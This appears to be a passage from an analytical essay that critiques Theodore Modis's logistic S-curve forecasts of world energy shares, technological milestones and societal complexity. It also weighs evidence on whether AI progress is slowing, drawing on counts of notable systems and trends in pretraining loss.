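About three years later, Modis updated the forecast in *Forecasting the Mix of World Energy Needs by mid-21st Century*. He now expected coal and oil to fall to 30% by 2050, gas to rise to 31%, and renewables to reach 28%, nearly all of it solar.

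Both papers relied on the annual statistical review published by the oil company BP, which the Energy Institute later took over. The Institute changed how it counts hydro, wind and solar power in its 2025 edition, so 2023 is the last year that compares directly with Modis's figures. His forecasts for that year, interpolated between the dates he gives, look like this beside the outcome:

| Share of world energy in 2023 | Modis, 2019 paper | Modis, update | Actual |
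|---|---|---|---|
| Coal and oil | 62% | 56% | 58% |
| Gas and hydro | 33% | 32% | 30% |
| Nuclear | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Renewables | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| World total (exajoules) | 594 | 605 | 620 |

The update's forecasts of shares were much more accurate, as one would expect with three more years of data. It was right about renewables, and its forecast that solar would overtake wind after 2024 also looks good. Solar produced about 2,100 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024 against wind's 2,500, and was growing several times as fast. But the update forecast that coal and oil use would fall slowly from 2022, to about 335 exajoules in 2023. The world used 360 exajoules that year, and consumption of both fuels rose to new records in 2024. The 2019 paper's forecast of 367 exajoules was closer.

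Modis's 2019 forecast for renewables failed almost at once, when they overtook nuclear power that same year, nearly twenty years earlier than he had predicted. He had put their share at 1.1% for 2018, although BP's review already gave 3.6% for 2017. His figure is close to BP's total for geothermal, biomass and waste alone, so he may have left out wind and solar by mistake. In the update, he attributed his different results to BP's restating its data in exajoules. A change of unit can't explain them, because it multiplies every fuel's figure by the same number and leaves the shares unchanged.

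The choice of years also affected the forecast. On the logarithmic plot, the combined line for coal and oil falls by about 0.009 a year in the 2019 forecast and by 0.040 in the update, more than four times as fast. Leaving out wind and solar power probably explains part of the difference, since it made coal and oil look steadier than they were. But Modis also fitted the update's line only to the years from 2012 to 2020. In 2020, the first year of the pandemic, people travelled less and oil lost share sharply. From 2012 to 2023 the actual fall was about 0.02 a year. At that rate, coal and oil would still have about 45% of the market in 2050.

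The same window affected nuclear power because it starts the year after the Fukushima accident, when Japan had shut down nearly all its reactors, so the line begins at a low point. In the update, nuclear power keeps a steady 4% of the market until 2050. In the 2019 paper, where Modis gave it whatever share the other sources left, it fell to 1%.

In the update, renewables get the remaining share, although the original rule gave it to the oldest competitor still growing and renewables are the newest. The forecast of 28% for renewables in 2050 therefore depends mainly on the steep fall in coal and oil, and hardly at all on the growth of wind and solar. If coal and oil keep ten more points of the market than Modis expects, and the other trend lines are right, renewables will get ten points less.

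Marchetti and Nakicenovic believed that twenty years of data were an excellent basis for a forecast, because two points are enough to fix a straight line and the rest only reduce noise, but this holds only if the line stays straight. A forecaster can check by refitting the line with different first and last years and publishing the range of results. Modis gives an error of +6% or −8% for the world's total energy use in 2050, but none for the individual fuels, because he could not reliably quantify the extra uncertainty in their shares. His two papers put coal and oil's share in that year from 30% to 56%.

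## Judging whether exponential growth is the start of an S-curve

Modis holds that every exponential is the early part of an S-curve. Anything that multiplies uses up a finite supply of something, such as food, customers or energy, so it can't keep growing by a constant percentage forever. If a bacterium divided every twenty minutes and all its descendants survived, the colony would outweigh the Earth in under two days.

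This argument is sound, but it applies equally to the bacteria after one hour and after forty, so a forecaster can't use it to predict when growth will slow. It also doesn't show that growth will follow a logistic curve once it slows. Modis has to establish both the timing and the shape of the curve from data to forecast that technological change is about to slow.

Limits can matter sooner than most people expect. If something grows at 20% a year, making its ceiling a thousand times higher delays the midpoint of the S-curve by only ln(1000)/0.2, or about 35 years. Modis could therefore be badly wrong about a ceiling and still roughly right about the century in which growth slows, although that would not help much with planning the next ten years.

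### What early data can show

Dividing the logistic equation by N gives the relative growth rate:

(1/N) dN/dt = α(1 − N/M)

At 5% of the ceiling, the growth rate of a logistic S-curve is only 5% below that of an exponential, so a technology that would otherwise grow at 20% a year grows at 19%. If each annual figure has an error of 5%, a growth rate calculated from two of them has an error of about seven percentage points, which would hide the one-point difference. Older data don't help much, because the two curves were even closer then.

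*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that early data are much more useful for estimating the growth rate than the ceiling, about which they provide very little information. Fits made before the midpoint tend to place the midpoint close to the present and the ceiling at about twice the present level. A forecaster who fits a logistic to early growth is therefore likely to conclude that growth is about to slow, even if it isn't. The paper cites a forecast from July 2020 that about 14 million people worldwide would eventually be infected with Covid-19. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many infections.

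They illustrate the problem with a simulation in which the true curve has a ceiling of 1, a growth rate of 1 and a midpoint at time 0. They took five points from the curve, at times −5 to −1, and added random errors with a standard deviation of 0.05, larger than the true values of the first three points. Over 500 repetitions, the estimated ceiling averaged 0.88 when the growth rate was unknown and 1.04 when they supplied the correct rate.

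Sandberg and colleagues conclude that knowing how the process works helps. That is probably true, but their simulation is weak evidence for it. They assumed beforehand that the ceiling was equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 2, so a program that ignored the data would have estimated exactly 1.

Sandberg and colleagues suggest Modis's own correction for the bias toward low ceilings as a partial remedy. It involves fitting the curve several times with different weights and keeping the highest ceiling. But no weighting can supply information missing from the data. In one of their examples, growth is exactly exponential until it reaches half the ceiling, so even perfect data from before that point fit any ceiling more than twice the present level. They therefore advise treating a ceiling estimated before the midpoint as a lower bound.

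### When growth slows without reaching a ceiling

Raymond Pearl, who helped revive the logistic in the 1920s, fitted it to US census figures from 1790 to 1910 and concluded that the population could never exceed 197 million. The US population passed that number in 1966 and reached 330 million in 2020 (Elitzur 2022, *A General Description of Growth Trends*).

Pearl was right that growth was slowing. In his fit, the growth rate fell to half its original value in 1914, when the population was 98.6 million. On a logistic, this happens at half the ceiling, so he had to conclude that the ceiling was twice 98.6 million. Elitzur instead considers a curve whose relative growth rate is

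α / (1 + N/Q)

where Q is the population at which the rate has halved. The rate keeps falling but never reaches zero, and the population eventually grows by a roughly constant number of people each year. With Pearl's own values, this curve gives 317 million for 2020, while his logistic gives 191 million.

Elitzur chose this curve knowing how the population had grown, so its accuracy does not show that Pearl should have preferred it. Modis could also object that immigration makes the United States a poor case of natural growth. But the example shows that a forecaster can correctly detect a slowdown and still be wrong about the ceiling, or about whether there is one.

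More data do not always show whether growth will level off. Elitzur found that a logistic and a curve with no ceiling fit American GDP from 1790 to 2020 about equally well. The logistic implies a GDP of $35 trillion in 2050 and a ceiling of $48 trillion, while the other curve gives $42 trillion in 2050.

### Kurzweil's reply

Ray Kurzweil, the American inventor who predicts a technological singularity in 2045, accepts that individual technologies follow S-curves. But he argues that when one technology levels off, another replaces it, as transistors replaced vacuum tubes, and that the successive S-curves add up to an exponential. Modis answers that they form one larger S-curve, because the resources available to the whole series are also finite.

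It is mathematically possible for exponential growth to continue or to be the start of a larger S-curve. Suppose a new technology arrives every twenty years and adds ten times as much computing power as the last, so that the additions are 1, 10, 100 and so on. The total then grows in steps along an exponential, at an average rate of ln(10)/20, or about 11.5% a year. If the additions are instead 1, 10, 60, 100, 60, 10 and 1, the total follows an S-curve, although it is identical to the exponential case through the first two technologies.

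Modis's answer therefore raises the same problem of early data for the cascade as a whole. He is surely right that the cascade can't continue forever, but he needs to show that it is already slowing. The best evidence would be several successive technologies that, on a measure chosen in advance, each bring a smaller proportional gain than the last or take longer to arrive. An independent estimate of a physical limit, such as how much computing a given amount of energy can support, would also help. A pause between two technologies would not be enough, since Kurzweil expects pauses too.

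### Milestones in human history

Modis looked for a slowdown in technology as a whole by studying milestones, the events he counts as major breaks in history. In 2002 he published a list of 28. The first is the Big Bang, and the last, dated 1995, combines the Internet and the sequencing of the human genome. The gaps between milestones had become much shorter, and he forecast that this acceleration was about to end.

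In a 2020 update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis compared two ways the series could continue. An exponential trend implied new milestones in 2008, 2015 and 2018, whereas a logistic implied one around 2033, perhaps a cluster of advances in AI, robotics, nanotechnology and bioengineering. He had seen no new milestone by 2020, and took this as confirmation that the idea of a singularity was unnecessary.

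Five years later, *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence* (Modis, 2025) counted AI as a milestone and dated it to 2023. The logistic's date was ten years later than that and the exponential's first date was fifteen years earlier, so the logistic did somewhat better.

However, this result depends on which events Modis counts. He recalls that when someone told him Facebook was as important as the Internet, he doubted that people would know what Facebook was in a thousand years. Yet his 2025 list includes social media, in the same milestone as AI. He says his dates mark when society began to feel an event's impact, which for social media was well before 2023. If he had made social media a separate milestone in about 2008, the exponential's first forecast would have been correct.

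The trend Modis rejected was also much faster than an ordinary exponential. After 1995 it implied gaps of 13, 7 and 3 years, each about half the previous one. Gaps that keep halving add up to a finite time, so there would have been infinitely many milestones by about 2021. The trend looks exponential only because Modis plots it against the milestone's number instead of its date. Elitzur argues that growth whose percentage rate keeps rising can't last, and this trend was certain to fail. Its failure is evidence against a singularity in the 2020s, but not against steady exponential growth in something like computing power.

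### How Modis gets a peak in complexity

In the preprint *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity*, Modis (2026) argues that society may now be at its most complex. He begins with the physicist Sean Carroll's analogy of cream mixing into coffee. The separate layers and the fully mixed cup are both easy to describe, but the swirls in between are complicated. Disorder, or entropy, rises throughout, while complexity rises and then falls. Modis assumes that entropy follows an S-curve and that complexity is its rate of change, so complexity follows a bell-shaped life cycle.

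He admits that this relationship doesn't always hold rigorously. He also can't use the analogy to predict when society will peak because, unlike a cup of coffee left alone, the Earth receives new energy from the Sun.

To measure complexity, Modis defines a milestone's importance as the complexity it adds multiplied by the time until the next milestone. He then assumes that all his milestones are equally important. The complexity each one adds is therefore, in arbitrary units,

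ΔC = 1/ΔT

where ΔT is the number of years to the next milestone. The industrial revolution, which he dates to 1800, gets 1/103 because modern physics followed in 1903.

The preprint covers 14 milestones, from the domestication of fire to AI. Modis fits the logistic life cycle to the first thirteen, using the milestone's number in place of time. The fit gives a growth rate of 0.81 per milestone and a midpoint at 13.7, between the Internet (number 13) and AI (number 14). He can't calculate AI's value from data because the next milestone hasn't happened, so he reads it off the curve. This gives a gap of about 27 years, which puts the next milestone in about 2050. The curve puts the one after that in about 2085, with longer gaps from then on.

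This measure does not depend on anything about the milestone itself. The Internet's complexity rose from 1/38 to 1/28 because AI arrived in 2023 instead of 2033, although the Internet was the same. If another milestone arrives in 2033, AI's value will be 1/10, nearly three times the fitted peak.

### Whether the peak is in the data

The last four gaps between milestones in the preprint are 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. Earlier gaps had shrunk by an average factor of about 2.5 per milestone, so the repeated 46 stands out. A reader might suspect that the whole bend comes from the date of one milestone, the group containing nuclear energy, DNA and the transistor, which Modis dates to 1949.

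But the curve still bends without the repeated gap. If the gaps after 1903 had kept shrinking by a factor of 2.5, the next three milestones would have taken about 64 years. They took 120, and moving the 1949 date doesn't change that total. Modis's 2025 paper also has a second set of dates, in which the last four gaps are 127, 55, 44 and 28 years. No gap repeats in this set, yet Modis gets almost the same curve, with a growth rate of 0.79 and a midpoint at 13.75.

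The earlier trend is partly a product of his method. To get the dates used in the preprint, he sorted events into time bins that widen by a constant factor towards the past, then averaged the dates in each bin. This tends to make the gaps between dates shrink by a constant factor towards the present, whatever happened in history.

The evidence for a peak is much weaker than the evidence for a bend. The thirteen values never fall, and the last is the highest. All of them come before the fitted midpoint, and Sandberg and colleagues found that estimates made from such data go wrong. The fitted ceiling is 0.185, about twice the values' total of 0.095. The estimated peak has also moved with the data. In 2002 Modis put it at the Internet, which was then the latest milestone, and it is now at AI.

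The recent dates fit steady exponential growth just as well. Suppose the number of milestones per year has grown by 0.84% annually since 1800. The table compares the implied gaps between milestones with those from Modis's fitted curve.

| Milestone | Modis's date | Actual years to next | Modis's curve | Steady exponential |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial revolution | 1800 | 103 | 149 | 103 |
| Modern physics | 1903 | 46 | 74 | 54 |
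| Nuclear energy, DNA, transistor | 1949 | 46 | 42 | 37 |
| Internet, human genome | 1995 | 28 | 29 | 28 |
| AI | 2023 | unknown | 27 | 23 |

The steady exponential has an advantage here because its growth rate is chosen using only recent dates, while Modis's curve has to fit all thirteen values. It also fails for the period before 1800, when the gaps shrank much faster. But it has no peak and still matches the recent dates with only one sizable error, placing the 1949 milestone in 1957, the year of Sputnik, which Modis groups with that milestone.

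The next milestone will hardly help to choose between the exponential forecast and Modis's, because the exponential puts it in 2046 and Modis in 2050. The milestone after that would help more, since the exponential puts it in 2065 and Modis in 2085.

Modis also points out that the annual increase in world population peaked in 1997, about 25 years before his complexity peak, roughly the time a newborn takes to start contributing to society. This is suggestive at best, because any two curves with a single peak will line up if you can choose the delay, and the complexity peak is the one in doubt.

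### Evidence from AI

Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, fitted a cascade of three logistic curves to the cumulative number of notable AI systems from 1950 to 2023. They found that the current wave was growing fastest in about 2024 and would fade around 2035–2040 without a fundamental breakthrough. A separate fit to the number of AI papers also put the fastest growth at about 2024.

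Both midpoints fall just after the end of the data, so these fits may have the same bias as Modis's. The forecast also leaves out any fourth wave, which Kurzweil expects. In Jin and colleagues' results, the second wave's ceiling is about 4 times as high as the first's, and the third's is about 26 times as high as the second's. Three waves are too few to establish a trend, but these do not suggest that successive waves are weakening.

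Counts of systems and papers also don't measure what AI can do. A more direct measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first stage of its training. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) released OpenAI's figures, and *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analysed them for METR, which evaluates AI models. Across 13 models, the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026, and by 0.156 a year after February 2026, about seven times as fast.

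In *gw's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) suggests one possible explanation, that two years of delayed research and spare computing power paid off at once. If so, the fast fall in loss could be a temporary catch-up. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss also leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which they learn to solve problems and write code. Techkoll (2026) reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* that two broader measures of capability have not broken their trends.

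The figures are still a good warning against mistaking a plateau for a permanent limit. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Don't Worry About the Vase, 2026) reports little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which OpenAI released almost three years apart. Someone who fitted an S-curve at the end of 2025 could easily have concluded that pretraining was nearly exhausted, and would have been wrong within months.

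But the acceleration doesn't show that the limit is far away. Loss has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, and the faster loss falls, the sooner it nears that floor. An accelerating trend can refute a forecast that its growth has already peaked, but it can't show how much growth remains, because a logistic curve grows fastest halfway to its limit.
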